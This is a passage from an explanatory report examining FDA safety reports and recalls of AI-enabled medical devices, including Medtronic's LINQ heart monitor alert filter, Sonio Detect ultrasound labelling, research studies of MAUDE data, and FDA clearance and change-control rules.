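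These percentages also exclude episodes the implant missed. If the implant detected 95 of every 100 AF episodes and the AI kept 99.2% of those, the clinic would see about 94. Of the six it didn't see, the implant would have missed five and the AI would have discarded about one.

The AI can still hide a real pause despite its 100% result. The test covered 2,766 detected pauses from 382 patients, but the published figures do not include how many were real. If 300 were, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. The later figure of 99.9% for Reveal LINQ shows that the AI occasionally removes a real pause.

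A similar filter from another company, Implicity, has the same trade-off. It removed 215 of 283 false episodes but also seven of 516 real ones, according to *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*.

The FDA's public summary for Reveal LINQ contains no such figures. The copy republished in Innolitics' *Reveal LINQ Insertable Cardiac Monitor, LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor* says only that all results met or exceeded the company's criteria. Some news coverage has misreported Medtronic's numbers. Brusco (2024) wrote that true alerts would fall by 98.2% and 99.9%, but these are the percentages of true alerts that the AI keeps.

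There is less evidence from routine use. Alexander and colleagues followed 445 patients in Scotland, nearly all with a Reveal LINQ, after their clinics switched on the AI in May 2025. The AI suppressed 1,007 of 3,516 alerts, including 120 for pauses. The study did not assess how this affected patients, and it reports no independent check that the suppressed alerts were false. The paper describes 12 months of follow-up, although it appeared less than 11 months after the AI was switched on.

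### The 16 reports and Medtronic's answers

Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It said that some of the others came from data display problems, not the AI, and that no patient had been harmed. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

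These explanations are plausible. A doctor could think the monitor had missed a rhythm when the clinic had set it to ignore that rhythm, or when the episode had reached CareLink but did not appear on the screen the doctor was using. But Medtronic has not said how many reports belong in each category, so outsiders cannot check whether the explanations cover all 16.

It is also unclear what Medtronic means by "device". If the term covers the whole system, the AI wrongly suppressed at most one episode, but if it covers only the implant, the AI could have suppressed others that the implant had correctly detected. Medtronic's remark about data display does not settle this, because it applies to only some of the incidents.

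The date and model in each report could rule out the AI in some cases. The FDA first cleared the AI for LINQ II on 11 June 2021 (FDA, 2021), and Medtronic released it in early 2022 (HMP Global Learning Network). Reveal LINQ monitors in the United States got it in May 2024, 13 months after the FDA cleared it for that model (Brusco). The Reuters count starts in January 2021, before either model had the AI. If any of the 16 reports concern a Reveal LINQ that missed a rhythm in 2022 or 2023, for example, the AI cannot have been responsible.

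LINQ monitors can also miss pauses without any AI error. In 2021, Medtronic found that after a partial electrical reset, a LINQ II could appear to be working while no longer detecting pauses, slow rhythms or certain extra beats. The company had received 37 complaints by 10 May, according to MassDevice's *Medtronic warns on Linq II insertable cardiac monitoring systems*. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic LINQ II* (2021) dates the start of Medtronic's class II recall to 14 May, four weeks before the FDA cleared the AI. This fault probably explains few if any of the 16 reports, since Medtronic found only one missed rhythm among them.

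The small number of reports is weak evidence of how often the AI hides a real episode. Medtronic based one analysis on 16,301 LINQ II patients. If a group that size averaged one true AF alert per patient a year, a filter that kept 99.2% of those alerts would hide about 130 a year. Many would be short episodes, and a later alert might reveal the same condition. Still, Medtronic's accuracy figures suggest that the AI hides many more real alerts than people report.

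Clinics rarely have a reason to report a hidden alert, because they don't know it existed. Someone usually has to find the rhythm another way, such as on a hospital ECG after the patient faints, and then notice that the monitor's data should have included it. Harm may also come much later. A patient with unnoticed AF might have a stroke months afterward, and the doctors treating the stroke might not connect it with a missing alert. The lack of injuries in the 16 reports is reassuring about those incidents but is weak evidence that missed alerts are harmless.

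### What Sonio Detect labels

During a routine pregnancy scan, a sonographer has to capture a standard set of images, called views, and check that each shows the right anatomy. Sonio Detect is an online program that helps with this task. Samsung Medison now owns its maker, the Paris company Sonio. A small program on the hospital's network sends each image from the ultrasound machine to Sonio's servers, which return the results during the scan.

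The software first identifies the view, such as a cross-section of the brain or the four chambers of the heart. It then identifies structures in that view and checks them against a list. For instance, a four-chamber view should show both ventricles and both atria. One of the brain views should not show the cerebellum, because its presence means the sonographer has the wrong cross-section. The software highlights in yellow anything it cannot verify. The sonographer can correct its results at any time, including by moving an image to a different view.

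Sonio Detect checks whether a scan is complete and does not diagnose disease. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) covered the clearance of Sonio Suspect, the company's separate product for finding anomalies. A wrong label from Detect could still affect a diagnosis. If the software marked a missing brain structure as present, a hurried sonographer might not look again. Failing to recognize a structure that is there would more likely delay the sonographer by a minute or two.

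### How Sonio tested the software

The FDA cleared the first version in July 2023. Sonio had tested it on more than 17,000 images and reported a sensitivity of 92%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Enabled Fetal Ultrasound Software Gets FDA Clearance*. The FDA cleared the second version on 26 April 2024, after a test on 36,769 images not used to develop the software. The table gives some results from the FDA's clearance file. Sensitivity here is the share of views or structures that the software detected when they were present. Specificity is the share of absent structures that it treated as absent.

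| What the software had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 first-trimester views | 91.4% | Not given |
| 18 later views | 93.7% | Not given |
| 8 brain structures, later scans | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| 6 heart and chest structures, first trimester | 86.1% | 93.8% |
| 21 heart and chest structures, later scans | 91.9% | 97.6% |
| 4 structures in placenta views, later scans | 96.7% | 85.6% |

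Some errors are therefore normal. In a scan with one image of each of the 18 views, the software would fail to recognize about one on average. Some of these failures would appear as a yellow warning and others as a wrong label, but the published figures do not separate the two. The specificity for the placenta views means that when a structure was absent, the software reported it as present about 14% of the time.

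The test evaluated the software alone. It did not measure how often sonographers notice a wrong label, or whether they perform better scans with the software than without it. Sonio did no clinical study, because the FDA did not need one to find the new version equivalent to the first.

### The complaint about wrong labels

The report to the FDA calls the AI algorithm "faulty" and alleges that it "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". Reuters does not give the number of images, describe the pregnancies involved or say who filed the report. The blunt wording suggests that a user filed it rather than the manufacturer, though manufacturers also repeat users' complaints in their reports.

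Sonio's application for clearance is further evidence that the report dates from June 2025, not June 2022, the date given in the caption under the article's pull quote. The company first applied for US clearance on 10 February 2023, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023), so a report from June 2022 would have concerned a product not yet cleared for sale in the United States. More than one syndicated copy of the Reuters text has the wrong year, so the error probably did not come from a republisher. The date of receipt in the MAUDE record would confirm the year directly.

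Given the later date, the complaint probably concerns the second version, the newest one with FDA clearance in June 2025. That version named structures but did not draw boxes around them, so "wrong body parts" more likely means that the software assigned images to the wrong views, or listed structures that did not belong there, than that it marked the wrong spot on an image.

The AI may not have been responsible even if the labels were wrong. The second version could also identify a view by reading text on the image, so a sonographer's mistyped note might have caused a wrong label. Sonio had tested the software only with ultrasound machines from GE, Samsung, Canon and Philips, and images from another brand's machines might have caused errors. A bad update to the online service could have affected many hospitals at once, but a single complaint fits a local problem slightly better.

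Samsung Medison told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. The report alleges that the software fails at its main task, which could affect safety if sonographers rely on it, though it does not allege harm. The company's reply, as Reuters quotes it, does not address whether the labels were wrong or whether Sonio investigated. The FDA receives more than a million device reports a year, so the lack of a request to Sonio is weak evidence that the software worked. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, did not answer Reuters' questions about Sonio Detect.

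On 16 March 2026, five weeks after the Reuters article, the FDA cleared a third version of Sonio's software. Sonio stated in its application that the second version had not had a design-related recall. The new version covers 40 views in later scans and can draw boxes around some structures. It detected 90.1% of those views in Sonio's test, compared with 93.7% for the second version, but the test images were different and there were more than twice as many views to tell apart. The clearance file does not mention the complaint.

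### What outsiders can learn from the reports

Medtronic reviewed the reports on its heart monitors and can compare the implant's stored ECGs with the AI's classifications and with what the clinic saw, which a doctor filing a report usually cannot do. If the company's conclusion is right, 15 of the 16 reports did not involve a missed rhythm, and a count based on the original complaints would badly misrepresent these incidents. But Medtronic has a financial interest in the answer and has not published the evidence.

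Its result also cannot be applied to the other reports on AI devices, because the 16 reports all concern one company's monitors and one kind of complaint. Even a random sample of 16 with one confirmed fault would be compatible with a true share of faults anywhere from almost zero to about 30%.

Readers can't tell from the Sonio report whether it describes a serious fault or an occasional error of the kind Sonio found in its own test. However, its allegation concerns AI more directly than those in the Medtronic reports. Sonio's AI mainly labels images, while a LINQ monitor can fail to show a rhythm because of the implant, the data connection, the AI or the display. A confirmed labeling error would therefore be better evidence of an AI mistake than a confirmed missed rhythm, unless Medtronic's records showed that the AI had classified the episode as false.

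Independent experts could check both kinds of complaint if the companies shared the data. For the monitors, they would need the ECG and the AI's classification for each of the 16 incidents. For Sonio Detect, they could run the hospital's images through the same version of the software and compare its labels with their own. A single image could confirm an error, but the experts would need many more to tell whether the software was making more mistakes than it had in testing.

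## What other studies of FDA safety records found

Several research teams have studied the FDA's safety records on AI devices, but none has established how many of the reported incidents AI caused. In the most direct attempt, reviewers judged that AI might have contributed to a quarter of the incidents, and could not tell for another third. A few products account for most of the reports, and many of the problems involved hardware or how people used the device.

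### The first attempts to find AI's role

The first systematic study appeared in 2023 and covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's review *From model failure to system harm* (2026). In 82% of the reports, the device had failed to capture usable data, often because of a mechanical or electrical fault. Only 25 reports (9%) described errors by an algorithm, and some of those algorithms may not have used machine learning. But one mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so these percentages mostly reflect that machine's faults.

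Only 7% of the reports involved problems with how people used a device, but more than half of those described harm, compared with 13% of the reports on device faults. Five reports concerned people who were having heart attacks when a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the algorithm may have worked as designed in all five cases. One of the five people delayed seeking care because of the result.

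*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices to see whether such reports could reveal safety problems with AI. Reviewers judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell, and the remaining 173 (40.3%) had no apparent link.

If AI also contributed to every unclear case, the share would be 60%. It could also be well below 25%, because "potentially related" does not mean that AI was found to be a cause. The range is too wide to estimate the share in other sets of reports, such as the 1,401 that Reuters counted.

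### A few products account for most reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices that the FDA had authorized in those years. They found that most of the reports concerned two products:

| Product | Reports | Share of the 943 | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux system for identifying microbes | 319 | 34% | The system named the wrong microbe |
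| Dario blood glucose monitor | 275 | 29% | The reading was wrong |
| All other products | 349 | 37% | Varied |

Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. This conflicts with their own breakdown, in which the four product codes with the most reports cover only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Four devices could not account for 98% unless some had more than one code. They may have meant 5% of devices, or about 41 of the 823 in their data, which would still mean the reports are heavily concentrated.

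*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices, found adverse-event reports for only 36 of them (5.2%). The 1,401 reports in the Reuters count are probably also concentrated in a small share of devices.

A product with many reports is not necessarily more dangerous than one with few, as the FDA's warnings about raw counts imply. Some of the Dario reports describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The WAVE Clinical Platform, a hospital monitoring system, had only two reports, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure caused severe harm, but another failure of this kind could.

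AI's role is also hard to isolate in the two main products. The bioMérieux system compares measurements of a sample with a collection of profiles of known microbes, and many of its errors seem to come from gaps in that collection. These gaps limit what the software can recognize, so the resulting errors are closer to AI errors than those caused by a broken part would be. With the other product, a wrong glucose reading could come from the test strip, the meter, the user or the app.

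### Missing details and wrong categories

Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices had more gaps than reports on devices in general. The event date was missing from 32% of AI device reports, compared with 21.9% of reports on all devices, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. None of the AI device reports gave the event's location. Some gaps arose because users would not help. In one Dario case, the company said the user refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

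The event type can also mislead readers about whether a device caused harm. Of the 943 reports, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths. Both deaths were of Dario users, and both reports indicated that the device was not involved.

Babic and colleagues also object to the "injury" label on a report about HeartFlow Analysis, which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries. A patient got a negative result, later had serious chest pain, and needed urgent treatment after doctors found that the result was wrong. HeartFlow blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software, so Babic and colleagues argue that the label was inaccurate. This example is weaker than the two deaths because, under FDA rules, user error can be a factor in a reportable event. The label may therefore have been correct even though the algorithm was not at fault.

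In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large language model could classify the reports better. They collected 1,852 reports on 1,247 AI devices, up to July 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign codes to the 1,841 with usable text, without showing it the original codes.

The model disagreed with the original event type in 119 reports (6.5%). In a sample of these disagreements, human reviewers who did not know which code was the model's preferred its choice 88% of the time, not counting ties. For the codes that describe what went wrong with the device, they preferred the model's choice 74% of the time. These figures measure which code better fits the report's text, so if the manufacturer's account is incomplete or wrong, the better-fitting code will be wrong too.

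All four human reviewers agreed with the model that three reports labeled as deaths should have been labeled as malfunctions. They also agreed that one report labeled as an injury should have been labeled as a death. That report described a 78-year-old stroke patient who vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner. According to the report, the equipment around her head and the position of the surveillance camera kept staff from noticing her distress. The scanner was on the FDA AI list, but nothing in the account that Li and colleagues quote involves AI.

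Hardware was a common problem in the rest of the data. Manufacturers' second most common problem code was for poor image quality, which they used mostly in reports on one ultrasound system, the Voluson SWIFT. Many of those reports described a faulty probe, so the model often classified them as "defective component" instead. A reader who saw only the manufacturer's code could easily suspect the image-processing software.

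### What "approximately double" means

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than reports, because the company has acknowledged a problem. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the 950 devices then on the FDA AI list to recall records for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), and 79 of the recalls (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. They describe this as "approximately double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices".

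That comparison concerns how early recalls happen, and does not mean that companies recall twice as many AI devices. The earlier study they cite, Dubin, Simon and colleagues' *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), found that companies had recalled 10.7% of devices with 510(k) clearance, compared with 6.3% of AI devices. More recently, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found a similar rate, 11.4%, for all other types of device cleared between 2008 and 2023.

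The share of recalls that come early is also a poor measure of risk because AI devices tend to be newer. Suppose 1% of devices are recalled each year, regardless of age. If researchers follow every device for two years, about half of the recalls they find will fall in the first year, compared with only about a tenth if they follow every device for ten years. Dubin and colleagues followed devices for two to 12 years, while many of the AI devices had been on the market for less than two.

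The two studies also counted recalls differently. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one problem could count several times. Dubin and colleagues combined a device's recalls if they occurred on the same date.

A fairer comparison uses the chance that a device has had a recall by a given age, which accounts for devices that researchers have followed for only a short time. Lee and colleagues found that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Dubin and colleagues found that 12.6% of devices with 510(k) clearance had a recall within nine years. At a steady rate, that would mean about 1.5% within one year and 7.2% within five.

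On that assumption, AI devices have about twice the usual risk in their first year, but only a slightly higher risk over five. However, most AI devices are for radiology, where Dubin and colleagues found a recall rate 1.57 times that of orthopedic devices, their reference group. Adjusting for this gives radiology devices a risk of about 2.3% within one year and 11% within five. The first-year gap is then much smaller, and AI devices have a lower risk over five years. These estimates are rough because they assume a steady recall rate, but they give little support to the idea that AI devices are unusually prone to recalls overall.

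### What companies recalled AI devices for

Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors. Another 44 were for delays or loss of function, and most of the rest were for physical or biochemical hazards. A measurement error could come from the AI, but also from a worn sensor or a contaminated chemical.

The 2025 study of 691 devices found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. Many of the software faults were ordinary, such as failing to start promptly or showing another patient's scan. The list also appears to include the 2021 recall of Medtronic's LINQ II, which began before the FDA cleared that monitor's AI. One device had 27 of the recalls, so recalls, like adverse-event reports, are concentrated in a few products.

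*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorized by August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43 (4.8%). Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the standalone software. AI is a larger part of most standalone programs than of a scanner, so standalone software would probably have the higher recall rate if AI errors caused most recalls. But errors in standalone software may be harder to notice, or companies may fix them with updates that they do not label as recalls.

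Adverse-event reports gave little warning of many of these recalls. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

### Whether clinical testing prevents recalls

Ren and colleagues, a team from Milan, Bern and Cardiff, wanted to know whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to have a recall. The simple comparison suggests they were:

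| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But these groups also differ in other ways. A company might add AI to a scanner without a new clinical study, and scanners have more parts that can fail. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to account for features such as hardware, medical specialty and the types of problem already reported. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The second figure is about a third higher than the first, compared with a threefold difference before the adjustment.

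The results are also very uncertain. Where information on clinical studies was missing, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the model's 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did. That threshold is fairly low, and with more than 30 factors in the model, some could meet it by chance.

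Their finding on use-related problems needs similar caution. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such problems, and the estimated recall rate was 3.33 times that of devices without them, with a range of 0.97 to 10.71. Ren and colleagues say this highlights safety challenges unique to AI, but they did not compare AI devices with non-AI devices. They also recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem, apparently without checking that the report came before the recall, and a recall can prompt users to report problems.

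Lee and colleagues found a stronger link. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more scanners and other equipment to more hospitals. The analysis did not adjust for hardware or for how widely hospitals used each device.

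Li and colleagues studied adverse-event reports instead of recalls. Devices with clinical testing received their first report at 0.43 times the rate of devices without it. Devices whose predicate already had reports received their first at about nine times the usual rate. Popularity may partly explain the second result, since the successor to a widely used product is likely to be widely used too.

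One result in the same analysis suggests that these links may not be causal. Changes to a device's software or algorithm were associated with nearly four times the rate of hardware reports, but showed no clear link with software reports. If algorithm changes were causing the failures, software reports should have increased most. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their model matched human reviewers only about 80% of the time when extracting these features from FDA documents.

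The three analyses all used the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and have many devices in common, so their results are not independent, though they agree in direction. Clinical testing plausibly catches some faults before launch, but its effect is probably much smaller than it appears from the raw recall rates.

### How the studies compare with Reuters

| Source | Records up to | AI devices | Reports or recalls | Share attributable to AI |
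|---|---|---|---|---|
| First systematic study (2023) | October 2021, from 2015 | 25 with reports | 266 reports | 9% described an algorithm error |
| *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* | 2024 at the latest | – | 429 reports | 25.2% potentially; 34.5% unclear |
| Babic and colleagues | 2023, from 2010 | 823 | 943 reports | No estimate |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | November 2024 | 691 | 489 reports; 113 recalls | No estimate |
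| Lee and colleagues | November 2024 | 950 | 182 recalls | No estimate |
| Ren and colleagues | August 2024 | 903 | 43 recalled devices | No estimate |
| Li and colleagues | July 2025 | 1,247 | 1,852 reports | No estimate |
| Reuters | October 2025, from 2021 | 1,357 list entries | 1,401 reports | No estimate; 8.2% mentioned software, algorithms or programming |

Li and colleagues' data are the closest match to the Reuters count. Their total of 1,852 reports is higher even though their data end three months earlier, probably because they include reports from before 2021. If both teams matched reports to devices in the same way, at least 451 of the 1,852 reports would date from before 2021.

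How researchers match reports to devices can make a large difference to the count. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports up to 2023, while the 2025 study of 691 devices found 489, even though its search was done almost a year later. The second study covered somewhat fewer devices, but that could explain the gap only if the missing devices included one of the products with hundreds of reports. Reuters' figure of 1,401 is therefore reasonable, but another team using a defensible method could get a very different one.

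The studies from 2025 and 2026 all started from the FDA's AI list, so they probably leave out TruDi and its recalls. Other countries' records would not easily fill such gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* searched several regulators' databases and found no AI-specific codes for devices. The amount of detail also varied widely between reports.

### Machine-learning failures that reports miss

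An adverse-event report usually describes one event and one patient, but many machine-learning failures can be detected only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be right, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong.

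A program's accuracy can also change when it meets different patients or equipment. Let x be the information the program receives, such as a scan, and y the patient's true condition. The probability of each combination is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often the program receives each kind of input, and P(y | x) is the chance of each condition given that input. Either can change after developers train the program.

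In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Suppose a program finds 95% of tumors on scans from one brand of scanner but only 75% on scans from another. A hospital that takes 90% of its scans on the first brand would detect 93% of tumors overall. If it bought more of the second brand and used the two equally, it would detect 85%, and with 200 tumors a year it would miss 30 instead of 14. Each miss would look like the occasional error that doctors expect, so they might not connect the misses with the new scanners.

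Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given a particular input. For example, developers might train a program to predict which patients will die after an infection. If a better drug then becomes available, patients with the same test results will be less likely to die, and the program will overestimate their risk. As an example of performance declining in practice, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US veterans' health system whose false alarms increased over time.

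A third failure is instability, where a program gives very different answers for patients who are alike in every way that matters medically. Babic and colleagues express the ideal as a mathematical condition, which for two patients x and x′ can be written as:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here f is the program's output, d measures how different the patients are, and L is a fixed limit on how fast the output may change. They imagine a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so flags harmless moles more often in pale patients. A doctor who sees one false alarm can't tell that skin color caused it without comparing similar patients.

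Babic and colleagues say that there is currently no way to report concept drift or covariate shift to the FDA, because neither is an adverse event. This is slightly too strong, since a manufacturer might have to report a malfunction if it found that a program's accuracy had fallen below its specification and that this could lead to serious harm. The larger problem is that someone has to discover the decline first, and a doctor or patient usually can't detect it from one wrong result.

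Software updates may also make even a well-described error hard to trace to a particular version of an algorithm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that records of updates and of adverse events are often not properly linked. They cite a 2026 study in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices examined had received software-version updates.

Some poor products may produce no reports. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a program's advice useless may just ignore it. They have no reason to tell the manufacturer, which has no malfunction to report.

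### Proposals for better reporting

Babic and colleagues mainly propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update. A company would have to report whether it had significantly changed a program's training data or whether hospitals had started using the program under substantially different conditions. The company would also compare results for similar patients to check for instability, and state how well the program worked for different groups.

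This would address failures that individual reports miss, but a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has bought new scanners or that its patients have changed. To measure accuracy, the manufacturer would also need hospitals to collect and share data on which patients turned out to have the disease. An update that listed only changes the company already knew about would be much cheaper but could miss the most dangerous declines in accuracy.

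They also want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That could prevent errors like the two Dario deaths, but an investigation could easily take longer than the 30 days manufacturers have to report. It would be safer to keep the deadline and add the investigators' findings later, since follow-up reports are already allowed.

They also suggest a label, like the nutrition label on food, that describes the patients on whom the company trained and tested the program. A hospital could then see, for instance, that a company had tested a program only on middle-aged white men in New York. The label could warn hospitals where accuracy was likely to decline, although it could not show that accuracy had declined since the test.

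Lee and colleagues propose acting earlier, either by requiring tests on patients before clearance or by issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies further evidence. Expiring clearances would let useful products reach patients sooner than required trials would, but hospitals might have to stop using a program they depend on.

Ren and colleagues favor combining safety data from several sources, and their results give this some support. Companies had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, compared with 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither. But the devices in both sources often had well-known problems that manufacturers had already acknowledged. Combining sources would be less useful for finding algorithm errors that nobody had noticed.

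To improve the reports that are filed, Li and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose codes and flag codes that do not match the text. A manufacturer could use such a tool before filing and add missing details while the people involved still remember the event. This would probably be the cheapest proposal to try. Reports that named the software version and the function in use would make it much easier to tell whether AI was involved.

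## How the FDA reviews AI devices and handles reports about them

A company can often add AI to a medical device without testing it on patients, and sometimes without a new FDA review. The FDA relies heavily on adverse-event reports to find problems that appear later, but it receives far more reports than its staff could investigate individually. It also lost many of its AI specialists in 2025. The FDA had cleared the products in the Reuters article before then, so those losses can't explain how the products reached the market.

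### When a software change needs a new clearance

A company that changes a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a major new use. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a company doesn't need to submit one if it is only fixing a security flaw or restoring the device to its cleared specification. For other software changes, it should submit one if the new version could create a risk of serious harm, alter a safeguard against such a risk, or significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function.

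The table applies these rules to an invented program that marks suspected tumors on mammograms.

| Change | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug that makes the program freeze | No, if the fix only restores the cleared performance |
| Retrain the AI so that it finds more tumors | Probably, unless the FDA has authorized the change in advance |
| Add an AI feature that measures tumors | Probably |
| Diagnose cancer instead of marking suspected tumors | Yes |

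The company first decides whether a change to its device requires a new clearance. If it decides not to apply, it records its reasons in its files, which FDA inspectors can ask to see but which the public usually can't see. Acclarent probably added AI to TruDi this way in 2021. Sonio, by contrast, obtained new clearances for the second and third versions of its ultrasound software.

Some medical software needs no clearance because the law does not define it as a device. The Congressional Research Service cites certain programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment and let the doctor independently review the basis for the advice. Their makers don't have to file device reports, so the programs' errors may never appear in MAUDE.

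### How AI can match a predicate without AI

Once the FDA accepts that a new device has the same purpose as its predicate and raises no different safety questions, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Suppose a company has an AI program that outlines arteries on a scan, and the predicate is an older product in which a technician draws the outlines by hand. Both products have the same purpose, and the main safety question for both is whether the outlines are accurate. The company could run the program on 500 scans that specialists have already outlined and show that its errors are no larger than the technician's. The FDA could then clear the program even though the predicate has no AI.

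This comparison can miss ways AI fails differently from a person. A technician who sees unusual anatomy can slow down or ask a colleague, while a program may draw a wrong outline with no warning. FDA reviewers have to judge whether this difference raises a new safety question or just calls for more test scans. If there is no suitable predicate, a company can instead seek De Novo classification for a device of low or moderate risk.

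### When companies must test devices on patients

Premarket approval usually requires clinical trials. For a 510(k), the FDA asks for clinical evidence only when other tests are not enough to show that the device is equivalent to its predicate, so makers of AI devices can often rely on laboratory tests and stored patient data.

The law also limits what information the FDA can demand. In 1997, Congress required the agency to take a "least burdensome" approach to devices, asking for only the minimum information needed to settle a regulatory question. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy, described this rule in a February 2026 report that criticized some FDA review teams as unpredictable and uncooperative.

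Testing software on stored scans does not show how it affects patients' care. Sonio's test on stored images, for example, could not show whether sonographers did better scans with the software. Similarly, a test on stored CT scans could show how often TruSeg labels an artery incorrectly, but not whether surgeons who use TruSeg check visible landmarks less often.

### What a change control plan allows

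Developers often retrain AI programs on new data, and applying for clearance each time would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for certain changes in advance. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorized it in 2022. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* dates the first final guidance on these plans to December 2024, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

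The company includes the predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and release them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. The guidance also covers which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

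For example, the maker of the mammogram program might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a test on 1,000 new scans and allow the company to release the update only if the program finds at least 90% of the tumors without raising more false alarms.

The FDA therefore reviews the test and the pass mark in advance instead of the finished update. A worse program could pass a weak test. If only 50 of the 1,000 scans contained a tumor, a program that really found 85% of tumors would have about a 22% chance of reaching the 90% mark. A larger test set would reduce that risk.

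The 2022 law also prevents unreviewed changes from accumulating across generations of products. A later applicant can use the originally cleared version as a predicate, but not a version the company changed under its plan.

TruDi's AI is very unlikely to have reached the market through one of these plans, because Acclarent launched it the year before Congress authorized them. But the plans could make future incidents harder to trace, because the version of a device in use may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

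### What the FDA does with a report

The FDA uses device reports to monitor performance, look for possible safety problems and weigh a product's benefits against its risks. If a report or a group of reports looks serious, the agency can ask the manufacturer for more information, inspect the company, warn the public or seek a recall. Companies start most recalls themselves.

The people who review new devices also track adverse events and help classify recalls, according to MedTech Dive. They work with FDA investigators who inspect companies and examine complaints. A shortage of reviewers can therefore affect both the review of a device before launch and the response to problems afterward.

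The FDA receives too many reports to investigate each one. Its *MDR Data Files* puts the number at more than two million a year, well above the average for 2019 to 2022. The agency's device center had 2,260 employees in 2024 and had lost about 22% of them by August 2025, MedTech Dive reported, citing ProPublica. Two million reports a year would be more than 1,100 for each remaining employee, including those who do other work. The FDA has to look for patterns and select the most worrying cases, which is difficult for AI devices because the reports have no field for AI.

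The device center issued 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices in 2025, more than in the previous year. Those figures cover all devices, so they don't show how well the center handles reports about AI devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked the staff and legal powers to manage device recalls effectively, according to Citeline.

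Outsiders usually can't tell whether the FDA followed up on a particular report. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Reuters that the agency doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters. The lack of a public response to the TruDi or Medtronic reports could mean the FDA found no problem, is still investigating, or hasn't looked closely.

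### Everhart's criticism and the department's reply

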